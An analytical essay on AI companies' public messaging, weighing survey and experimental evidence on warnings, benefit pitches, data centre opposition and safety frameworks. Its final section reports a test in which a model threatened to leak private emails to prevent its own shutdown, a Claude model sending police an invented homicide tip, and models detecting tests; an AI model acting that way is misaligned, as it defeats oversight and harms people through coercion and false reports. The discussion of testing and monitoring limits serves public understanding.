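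Brief arguments have weaker effects. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so many of their answers were probably noise.

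The appeal to expert opinion did worst, although people who warn of extinction often rely on it. Participants were told that experts give extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". But their own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%, and a commenter on the post suggested that the experts' figure had pulled these estimates down. An executive who cites a 5% risk to alarm the public might therefore reassure some people instead. Even Hubinger's "more than 10%" is close to the participants' median.

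A longer warning, delivered in person, seems to have had more effect. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. The researchers could match surveys from before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 people present.

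The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the respondents gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted everyone who picked "40–60%" as 50% and everyone who picked "60–80%" as 70%. The median is the middle person's answer, so it can rise by 20 points when a few people move up one range.

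Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But people who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. There was also no control group, one of the two authors was the speaker, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him after listening to him for an hour.

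### Jobs before extinction

Campaigners have asked what kind of warning would get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about extinction ranked lowest. The messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing well.

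The researchers want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. Their possible explanations are that people avoid reminders of death and can't relate an AI takeover to anything in their own lives, but the researchers did not test either one.

This method would have put one message first and another last even if all 18 had alarmed people or none had had any effect. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about catastrophe raise concern about it. The winning theme also has a weakness, because people in focus groups who cared a great deal about jobs seldom saw them as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

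The ranking matters for the August dispute because Amodei is best known for a forecast about jobs. If his warnings did turn people against AI, his jobs forecast is more likely to be the reason than anything he wrote about extinction.

### Fear and the chance to do something

Researchers have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *From Emotion to Expression* (2026) summarises the best-known theory, Kim Witte's extended parallel process model of 1992. In this model, a person who hears a warning first judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. She ignores the message if the threat seems trivial, but if it frightens her, she considers whether the remedy works and whether she can carry it out, which researchers call efficacy.

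Frightened people will act against a danger if they believe in the remedy. If they see no way out, they will try to get rid of the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet might call a helpline if the packet gives a number, and might otherwise buy a case to cover the picture. The model therefore predicts that a more frightening warning can be less effective. When Witte and Mike Allen pooled the research in 2000, they found that strong fear worked best with a clear remedy and could have the opposite effect without one.

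A later and larger review, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015), supports only part of this. It combined 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the communicators wanted. This effect is modest. A typical person who received such a message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group. Messages that included a statement about efficacy worked better, as Witte expected. But the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired, so leaving out the remedy seems to weaken a warning without making it counterproductive.

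These results may not apply to AI. People can get vaccinated against flu, but they have no comparable way to protect themselves from a superintelligence, and any remedy depends on companies and governments that they may not trust. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is close to a pure example of a warning that describes a severe threat and offers no effective response.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted her results on the Effective Altruism Forum, ran a similar experiment with 1,200 Americans. She randomly assigned them to read nothing or one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article described only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved on to hope.

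The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk of extinction the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of those who read nothing. Its effect would probably have been larger if readers had not found it less credible. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, apparently because they were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in development most.

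These results fit the 2015 review better than Witte's model, because an article that offered no remedy still made people more willing to support one. The results are tentative, because there was only one article of each kind and something other than its emotional tone may have made the difference. Johanna also measured credibility and confidence in regulation instead of varying them, and she asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

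The hostility that worries Baker also differs from the defensive reaction in Witte's model. People who react defensively to a warning stop believing in the danger, whereas most Americans want AI to slow down. Some of what the industry calls a backlash may be people using the only remedy available to them, which is to object to a data centre at a local planning meeting. Platformer, a technology newsletter, cites a Data Center Watch analysis that found opponents had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. No experiment has tested whether people go to these meetings because they fear AI, and many may care only about their electricity bills.

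### The name on the warning

There is much less evidence on Amodei's explanation, which is about who is speaking. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, asked American adults whose guidance on AI safety they trusted. They named sources including university researchers, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody. But asking people whom they trust is a poor way to find out who would change their minds.

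Some focus groups from the summer of 2026 come closer to testing the effects of warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used a dial to record their reactions while they listened to a case for regulating AI. In July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

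For the August round, the writers removed the three names and told the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. This result is consistent with people distrusting executives, but also with people finding an actual break-in more convincing than a prediction from anybody, however trustworthy. The writers had also made other changes to the script, including an admission that the subject sounds like science fiction. Engagious does not report how many people took part, and nobody assigned them to the two scripts at random.

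The same groups heard an optimistic script and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, which suggests that Baker's advice may not work well. The participants also supported the specific safety rules in the script whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners for those rules may not need to mention extinction.

*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the design and data, but no findings, from an April 2026 experiment that varied who described a risk from AI. Each of 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at an imitation of a post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post was attributed to one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists and governments, and participants reported their trust in AI before and after seeing it. About 106 people saw each source, so a comparison of companies with scientists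 could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of a frightening message in the 2015 review. The results might also differ in the United States, where people may view both companies and scientists differently.

According to Ma, Amodei wrote that honesty about the risks is "no worse than, and may in fact be better than", ignoring them for a company's credibility. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, although it deals with ordinary product warnings. Among 500 participants, those who saw a notice about the risks of asking chatbots for health information rated their trust in chatbots at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw no notice. They also thought less of the chatbots' competence and integrity.

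Warnings can therefore lower trust in a product, but Amodei's claim is about trust in the company. A customer who reads an honest label might trust the chatbot less but its maker more, and the experiment measured only trust in the chatbot. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice, the people who saw the notice may also have had the more accurate view, so their lower rating shouldn't be counted as damage.

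### Concern about AI since 2021

Even a perfect experiment would show only the effects that warnings can have. To judge Baker's charge, which is about the effects they have already had, people usually look at polls. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

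| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came in the eight months after December 2022. In that period, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the statement on extinction, and more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause. But ChatGPT was only two weeks old at the time of the December survey. By the following August, millions of people had used it, OpenAI had released a much stronger model, and Hollywood's writers had gone on strike partly over AI. The warnings came when they did because of the products, so surveys taken months apart can't separate their effects.

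The later figures don't fit Baker's view well. Amodei made his jobs forecast in May 2025 and published his long essay on the dangers in January 2026, yet the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited barely moved. If his warnings were a major cause of public hostility, we would expect that share to rise. Baker could still be right, because Pew's question has only three answers and doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now furious gives the same answer as before. The backlash of 2026 could consist largely of people who had been uneasy for years and have now begun to act.

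People had many reasons besides the warnings to distrust AI. In a May 2026 Gallup survey reported by Platformer, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. The number of organised groups fighting data centres had doubled to 833. Employers were also blaming AI for layoffs, whether or not it was responsible, and in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

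The effect of Coxon's resignation should be easier to measure, because his warning reached a huge audience within days. The year's polls on the pace of AI development show no jump afterward, but differences in their wording could hide a change of several points. A pollster who had asked the same question every day through early September could have compared answers from just before and just after his thread, when little else had changed.

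### How far this settles the dispute

Baker is right that a warning can make people think worse of AI, as the catastrophe articles in Hou's experiment did, at least while people are answering a questionnaire. Any one person's warnings are much less likely to explain the national mood. In AI Impacts' main poll, the people who raised their estimates outnumbered those who lowered them by only 5% of the sample. If a warning reached half of all adults and made a net 5% of them mainly concerned about AI, Pew's figure would rise by 2.5 points, compared with the 14 points it rose between 2022 and 2023. Even 2.5 points may be too high, because becoming mainly concerned is probably a bigger step than raising an estimate.

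The effects of dozens of warnings over several years might add up, or the later warnings might reach only people whom the earlier ones had already persuaded. The experiments don't show which is true, because nearly all of them measured opinions within minutes. The short messages in the FrameWorks Institute's framing tests changed beliefs by a few per cent at most, and nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day.

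Amodei's account has a different weakness, because nobody has shown that distrust of AI companies caused the hostility to AI and not the other way round. The distrust is widespread, and the July focus groups suggest that it limits what the companies' leaders can achieve by warning people. His view and Baker's could both be right, since a warning might do more damage when listeners already suspect the speaker of planning to profit from the danger.

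Researchers could test without much difficulty whether a warning's effect depends on who signs it. They would need about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between a warning signed by Amodei and the same warning signed by an independent scientist. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 people for their third study alone, enough for both versions and a control group. Surveying the same people again a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

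## Why the benefits have been hard to explain

Amodei begins *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the essay he cited when he rejected Baker's charge, by explaining why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits and would probably keep talking mostly about risks. He thought market forces would deliver many of the benefits anyway, but people could still change the risks. He also thought that companies praising their own technology sound like propagandists, that some AI leaders talk like prophets, and that enthusiasm about uploaded minds and space travel puts most people off.

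Part of what Altman calls a failure to explain was deliberate. That choice made sense in 2024 if the benefits were coming whatever the public thought. By 2026 local opponents were delaying the data centres that AI runs on, so public opinion can delay the benefits too.

### Three pitches

Amodei's essay describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", the "country of geniuses" that later appeared in his warnings. He guesses that such AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in that time. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive much of the progress in biology, and he thinks that having many more talented researchers could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. He expects the faster progress to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

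He thinks cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and a 95% fall would take nearly 150 years. AI would therefore have to do more than fit a century of progress into a decade. Some of the past decline also came from people quitting smoking, which laboratory research can't speed up.

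Altman published his own optimistic essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, in June 2025. He expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, while people would still love their families and swim in lakes. He mentioned "whole classes of jobs going away" in half a sentence. He added that the world would be getting rich so quickly that it could consider policies it never could before, but he did not name any.

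Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read Altman's post, and takes the post's thesis to be that AI is all upside. That is a little unfair, because Altman also wrote that somebody has to solve alignment first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* makes a better objection, that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be.

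By August 2026 Altman was mocking such promises. On Senra's podcast he imagined an industry announcing, "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts", including a cure for cancer, and telling people to stop complaining and leave the decisions to it. He called this "a terrible sales pitch". Many listeners again thought he meant Amodei. But The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman* noted that Altman had suggested a year earlier that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing power might find a cure for cancer. In June 2026 he had described a new data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, as a place where this would happen.

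He wanted to talk about personal freedom instead, and predicted "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses". He thinks AI can lower two of the usual barriers to starting a business, a lack of money and a lack of technical skill, according to *We are about to see the greatest boom in people starting smaller* (Kelly, 2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports that he also said people nervous about AI's risks are too ready to give up liberty for safety.

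The parody identifies a real weakness in the earlier pitches, since people who receive gifts don't get a say. But starting a business gives someone control only over her own work, not over how fast OpenAI develops its models or where it builds. Only about one in ten American workers is self-employed. Cheap AI would also help her competitors as much as it helps her. Altman wrote in 2025 that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum anyone needs to compete. A shop that does its accounts with AI has an advantage until the shop next door does the same. After that, customers may get most of the gain through lower prices, and the bookkeeper both shops used to pay has lost their business.

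### Benefits later, costs now

In August Amodei called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and said most people thought it deceptive. In November he made the claim himself in a 42-minute video for investors, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" and that he thought this would take less than a decade (TechSpot, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*, 2026).

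The deadline roughly matched the one in his essay, which had imagined these results arriving between 2031 and 2036 if powerful AI came early. The clip that spread online did not include the qualifications he had made in 2024. He had expected some rare cancers to persist, thought existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and warned that everything he was saying "could very easily be wrong".

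*Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, was among those who called the timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the drug company's chief executive objected too. Marcus compared Amodei with Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. That comparison goes too far, because Holmes lied about what her machines could already do, while Amodei was making a forecast. The chief executive's doubts are more interesting, because Eli Lilly would profit from faster drug discovery.

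In his essay, Amodei anticipates the objection that clinical trials are slow. He argues that they take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any effect. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. But those trials could finish quickly because thousands of people were catching the virus every day. To find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait for people in the untreated group to develop it. Amodei accepts that some studies in humans take decades, and suggests that AI may find better early signs of whether a treatment is working.

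Suppose a listener thinks the promise has a one-in-five chance of coming true, and values a benefit 5% less for each year she has to wait. If a company promises her something in ten years that would be worth $1,000 to her today, the promise is worth 0.2 × 0.95¹⁰ × $1,000, or about $120. An extra $10 a month on her electricity bill would cancel that out within a year. The promise would be worth $200 if the benefit came today but she still doubted it, and about $600 if she were certain of it but still had to wait. A company would therefore gain more from being believed than from bringing the date forward, and promising a date that doctors call impossible makes the company harder to believe.

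People might be more confident in the benefits of AI if the AI they already use impressed them. In its September column on the "AI twilight zone", Axios contrasted a mid-career manager with a data scientist at Anthropic. The manager uses AI mostly as a search engine and to write better emails, finds it sometimes delightful and sometimes unimpressive, and doesn't understand the hype. The data scientist watches rapidly improving models all day and spends evenings with people who discuss whether they will cure cancer or destroy humanity. Employees like him use new models weeks before the public and see early results from the next ones, so they are often excited or frightened by things the manager can't check.

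The companies' own advertising can make the technology seem trivial. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, the branding columnist Rob Walker describes an email from ChatGPT that suggested using it to "draft a kind text asking to reschedule" a meeting. The email arrived around the time OpenAI and Anthropic warned that their new security tools were too dangerous for general release.

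Even people who use AI a great deal may do so because they feel they have to. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a report in which a 20-year-old student at the University of North Carolina said she felt she had to learn to use AI to stay competitive for jobs, even if this conflicted with her ethics. Altman could count her as a satisfied user even though she felt pressured to use it.

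### The data centre next door

Data centres combine many of these difficulties. By CNBC's count, opponents blocked or delayed 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 48 worth over $150 billion in all of 2025. Some of these projects may still go ahead, so the companies have not lost all that money. But opposition was clearly spreading, and the average project affected was smaller, at about $1.7 billion, down from $3.1 billion.

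People who live near data centres complain about electricity bills, water use, noise, pollution and the look of the buildings. Altman addressed electricity and water use in his 2025 essay, writing that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second, and about a fifteenth of a teaspoon of water. These figures might reassure a user who feels guilty about asking a question, but they do little to reassure the neighbours of a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses as much electricity in an hour as nearly three billion such queries.

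A project can be good for the country and still meet fierce resistance. Suppose a data centre improves a service for 50 million people, each of whom values the improvement at $10 a year. It also costs 5,000 nearby households $2,000 a year each, through noise, higher bills and lower house prices. The gains come to $500 million a year and the losses to $10 million, but people are much more likely to go to a planning meeting over $2,000 than over $10. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

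On these figures, compensating every household in full would take only 2% of the gains. Companies have begun to make such offers. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. That would keep neighbours' bills from rising because of Microsoft, but it would not give them any benefit that people elsewhere don't also get. It also wouldn't help people who oppose a data centre because they expect AI to take their jobs, and people who already distrust the company may see a more generous offer as a bribe.

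Residents can also object to how the decision was made. In one week in spring 2026, Maine moved forward with a statewide ban on data centres, and a $6 billion project in Missouri fell through after voters voted out half the city council over it. Altman says he wants people to "deeply control the future", and these voters exercised some control over it, but by opposing what an AI company would want.

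Better explanations would not get every project built. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* that the main obstacle in Europe is electricity grid capacity. Denmark has about 60 gigawatts of projects waiting for a connection, more than eight times its peak demand.

### What the companies have delivered

Amodei thinks AI companies will win over the public when they produce results. In his August post, he rejected a "glitzy marketing campaign" and wrote that "actually curing cancer" would work instead. He said that by far the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

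AI has already produced some medical benefits, though most have not come from the companies that make the promises. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists who used AI found 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without AI. The AI group had no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in that group, but the difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%, which matters wherever radiologists are scarce.

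The main beneficiaries are the women whose cancers the radiologists caught earlier, and few of them are likely to connect their diagnosis with ChatGPT or Claude. They would be right not to, because ScreenPoint Medical, a specialist Dutch company, made the software that reads the mammograms. Walker lists early cancer detection among the good stories that the big AI brands could tell, but if OpenAI told this one, it would be taking credit for another company's work. The vagueness of "AI" might help it do so, since the FrameWorks Institute's interviewees applied the term to almost any impressive technology.

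Google DeepMind has a better claim to its own success. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and Demis Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Biologists benefited first, because they could look up a structure that might have taken years to work out in a laboratory. Patients may benefit later through new drugs, but those drugs will carry a drug company's name. Amodei's essay reasonably treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle for AI in biology. AlphaFold is weaker evidence for what chatbots will do, because it is a specialised system that came out before ChatGPT.

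People credit OpenAI and Anthropic for help with writing, programming and other everyday work because they can see where the help comes from. But an employee who finishes a report in half the time may just get another one to write, and then her employer receives most of the benefit.

Delivering a cure might not win much trust either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that an OpenAI employee replied to Amodei that the drug industry constantly produces advances and remains among the least trusted. The employee said people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with power. This comparison is a serious problem for Amodei's theory, but people who distrust drug companies mostly still take the drugs. A cure for cancer could likewise make people want AI more without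 making them like Anthropic, and it would weaken the complaint that AI's benefits are imaginary.

### "Please shut up"

Developers have to explain the benefits while warning of disaster. Axios observed in September that "almost every version of the pitch sounds suspicious". When a company says today's AI will transform people's lives, they look at their own experience and wonder why it is considered so important. Telling them that future AI will be vastly more powerful leads them to ask why the company is racing to build it.

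Amodei thinks the messages about risks and benefits belong together. He wrote in 2024 that risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. In the November video he added that society will trust the company that gets the risks right to build the benefits. The blogger Manton Reece called this the most compelling justification for Anthropic's approach that he had seen. But in *Disease relics* (2026) Reece doubted it would work, because too much gloom might lead people to trust no AI company.

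*‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026) quotes a letter of 5 October in which Senator Moreno told Amodei that he did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk about how the technology could improve lives, strengthen national security and defend against the threats he was warning about.

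An investor can accept both messages without contradiction. If AI kills everyone, her shares won't matter, so she only needs to ask what Anthropic will be worth if it doesn't. Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue, so they evidently expected large gains. Investors choose to bet on the future benefits and can profit if they are right, but Americans who never buy a share would face the same danger without having chosen it.

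Later that month, lawmakers and White House advisers told Axios that AI's leaders had become a political liability. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) summarised their message as telling executives to shut up and build their products safely. Lawmakers complained that executives swung between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Republican from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" trying to sell AI's value, and found it hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, objected to Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things in exchange for the benefits. He said people could not trust billionaires with decisions about their safety.

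Officials were also angry with Anthropic for saying too little. Amodei had attended the White House gathering in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official said. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies as soon as it finished its reviews.

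Officials can want both fewer speeches about hypothetical disasters and faster reports of real incidents without contradicting themselves. But an executive who followed the advice to "do less" would have to be careful to cut only the speeches. Silence about extinction might calm voters for a while, but if it then emerged that the company had known about an incident, its silence would look like concealment.

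### Whether better messages would help

AI companies have publicly promoted the benefits of AI. Several advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026, where 30 seconds of airtime cost about $8 million. Walker thought much of this advertising was too grand to stick, and quoted the slogan "You can just build things". That summer, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay calling it "surprising" that so many AI developers were "filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, was unimpressed by his promise that AI would "free up time for the things you enjoy". The promise was awkward because his company had dismissed nearly 8,000 people that year. In October, OpenAI told Axios that it was "talking with people around the country" about the benefits.

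Curi judged that these efforts had failed to win people over, and cited a recent poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which most Americans saw AI as bad for society. The poll doesn't quite show that the efforts failed, because opinion might have been worse without them. A company could test whether its ads change opinion by running them in some cities but not others, and surveying residents of both groups of cities before and after the campaign. Large advertisers routinely run such tests to measure how ads affect sales.

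The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its early backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. This spending buys influence over elections but does little to explain AI's benefits. It may even do harm, since Senator Chris Murphy told Curi that Democrats should make the industry's political money an issue in its own right.

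Private lobbying seems to have achieved more. In October Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the administration whether companies had persuaded it to weaken its rules for testing new models. 李 describes their account, which relies on press reports, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. A draft from May 2026 would have required a 60-day government evaluation of each frontier model, followed by 75 days of testing with limited users, and let the government block dangerous models. After executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the scheme became voluntary. Officials then cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 after Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly complained to Trump. If the senators are right, a few executives changed the policy within weeks, which would support the suspicion that the public gets no say.

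Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, thinks better communication would work. He told Axios that "tech people have never been great communicators" and that the first AI company to understand how to shape its message is "going to win". He cited as a model Google's early advertisements in which a father writes messages to his daughter. Walker makes a similar case, asking readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy attention spans or undermine democracy.

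Jobs's silence on those subjects helped to sell phones, but it did not prevent the harms, and it may have contributed to the distrust of technology companies that Amodei now complains about. Wilkins argues that executives treat public anger as a problem of trust that they can fix with "a little razzle-dazzle", but that people object to what AI is doing to their lives for the benefit of a few powerful corporations. He exaggerates in suggesting that AI is making everybody's life worse, since many people plainly find it useful. But the focus groups that heard an optimistic script in August did not believe many of its claims, which is a bad sign for a campaign built on similar ones.

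Argenti and Wilkins are partly talking about different problems. A touching advertisement can persuade someone to try a product, and Argenti may well be right that it would help one AI company take customers from another. But ChatGPT already has about a billion users, so the industry as a whole has little trouble getting people to try AI. People can use AI every day and still reject a data centre, as the voters in Missouri may have done.

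## Why the safeguards and remedies have been hard to explain

Even if developers described AI's benefits better, people would still ask what anyone plans to do about the harms. Altman counted not answering that question as the other half of the industry's failure. Two months before his interview, Amodei had rejected the view that AI has a "PR problem" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that people are worried because "they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and that their concern is democratic accountability working as it should. On this view, developers need better safeguards and remedies to explain, and the essay proposes remedies for both catastrophe and job loss.

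### What developers do about catastrophe

Before releasing a model, developers try to get it to do dangerous things, such as helping with a cyberattack or resisting a shutdown. In 2025, Amodei compared these tests to wind tunnel trials, which expose an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* describes one of his examples, a test in which Anthropic's latest model threatened to reveal private emails to prevent its own shutdown. An engineer would consider that test a success because it exposed a defect, but someone who saw only the headline would think Anthropic had built a model that blackmails people. This makes it hard to reassure the public by describing successful tests.

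Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and never get a harmful answer. They can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would still give no harmful answers in 1,000 attempts about one time in 20. Over a million similar requests, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful answers. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may not hold because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

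Safety frameworks tie precautions to test results. A company might promise to tighten security and restrict a model's use before releasing it if tests show that the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy and says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted similar approaches. In December 2025, Anthropic published a plan for complying with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control among the risks the plan covers.

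A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company does with what it promised. But the company usually sets the thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them, and can rewrite the document. Anthropic has already amended one of its core principles. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accuses the company of dropping a "veneer of safety". She thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about everyday chatbot errors.

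Amodei has a reasonable argument for flexible rules. He writes that a fixed list of requirements can easily direct 95% of a company's compliance effort to things that matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. But the public can't easily tell whether a company is changing a rule because it is useless or because it is inconvenient.

Another safeguard is to train models on written values. Amodei's January essay relies heavily on Claude's constitution, a set of "values and principles" that, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model takes into account during every training task. Publishing the constitution shows what Anthropic intended and helps users notice when Claude departs from it, but doesn't show that Claude has adopted the values, because a model that only imitated them under supervision would give the same answers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word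 essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, points out that the constitution also sets Claude apart from rival products. He calls the essay as much "a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, though he doesn't doubt Amodei's sincerity.

Monitoring can catch problems that tests miss, but only after they happen. During a test in 2026, a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Two months could be far too long for something more dangerous than a false tip, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the company.

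Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. The same limit applies to good news. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed a training delay in November. Outsiders learned of the delay because he chose to tell them.

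Legislation could take some of these choices away from the companies. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency. Amodei says this was because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. According to a California Assembly paper, such rules require developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks but don't set any standard. A developer that did very little could presumably still comply, as long as it disclosed this.

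By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would check models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. The government could block a model with unacceptable risks. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would apply only to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

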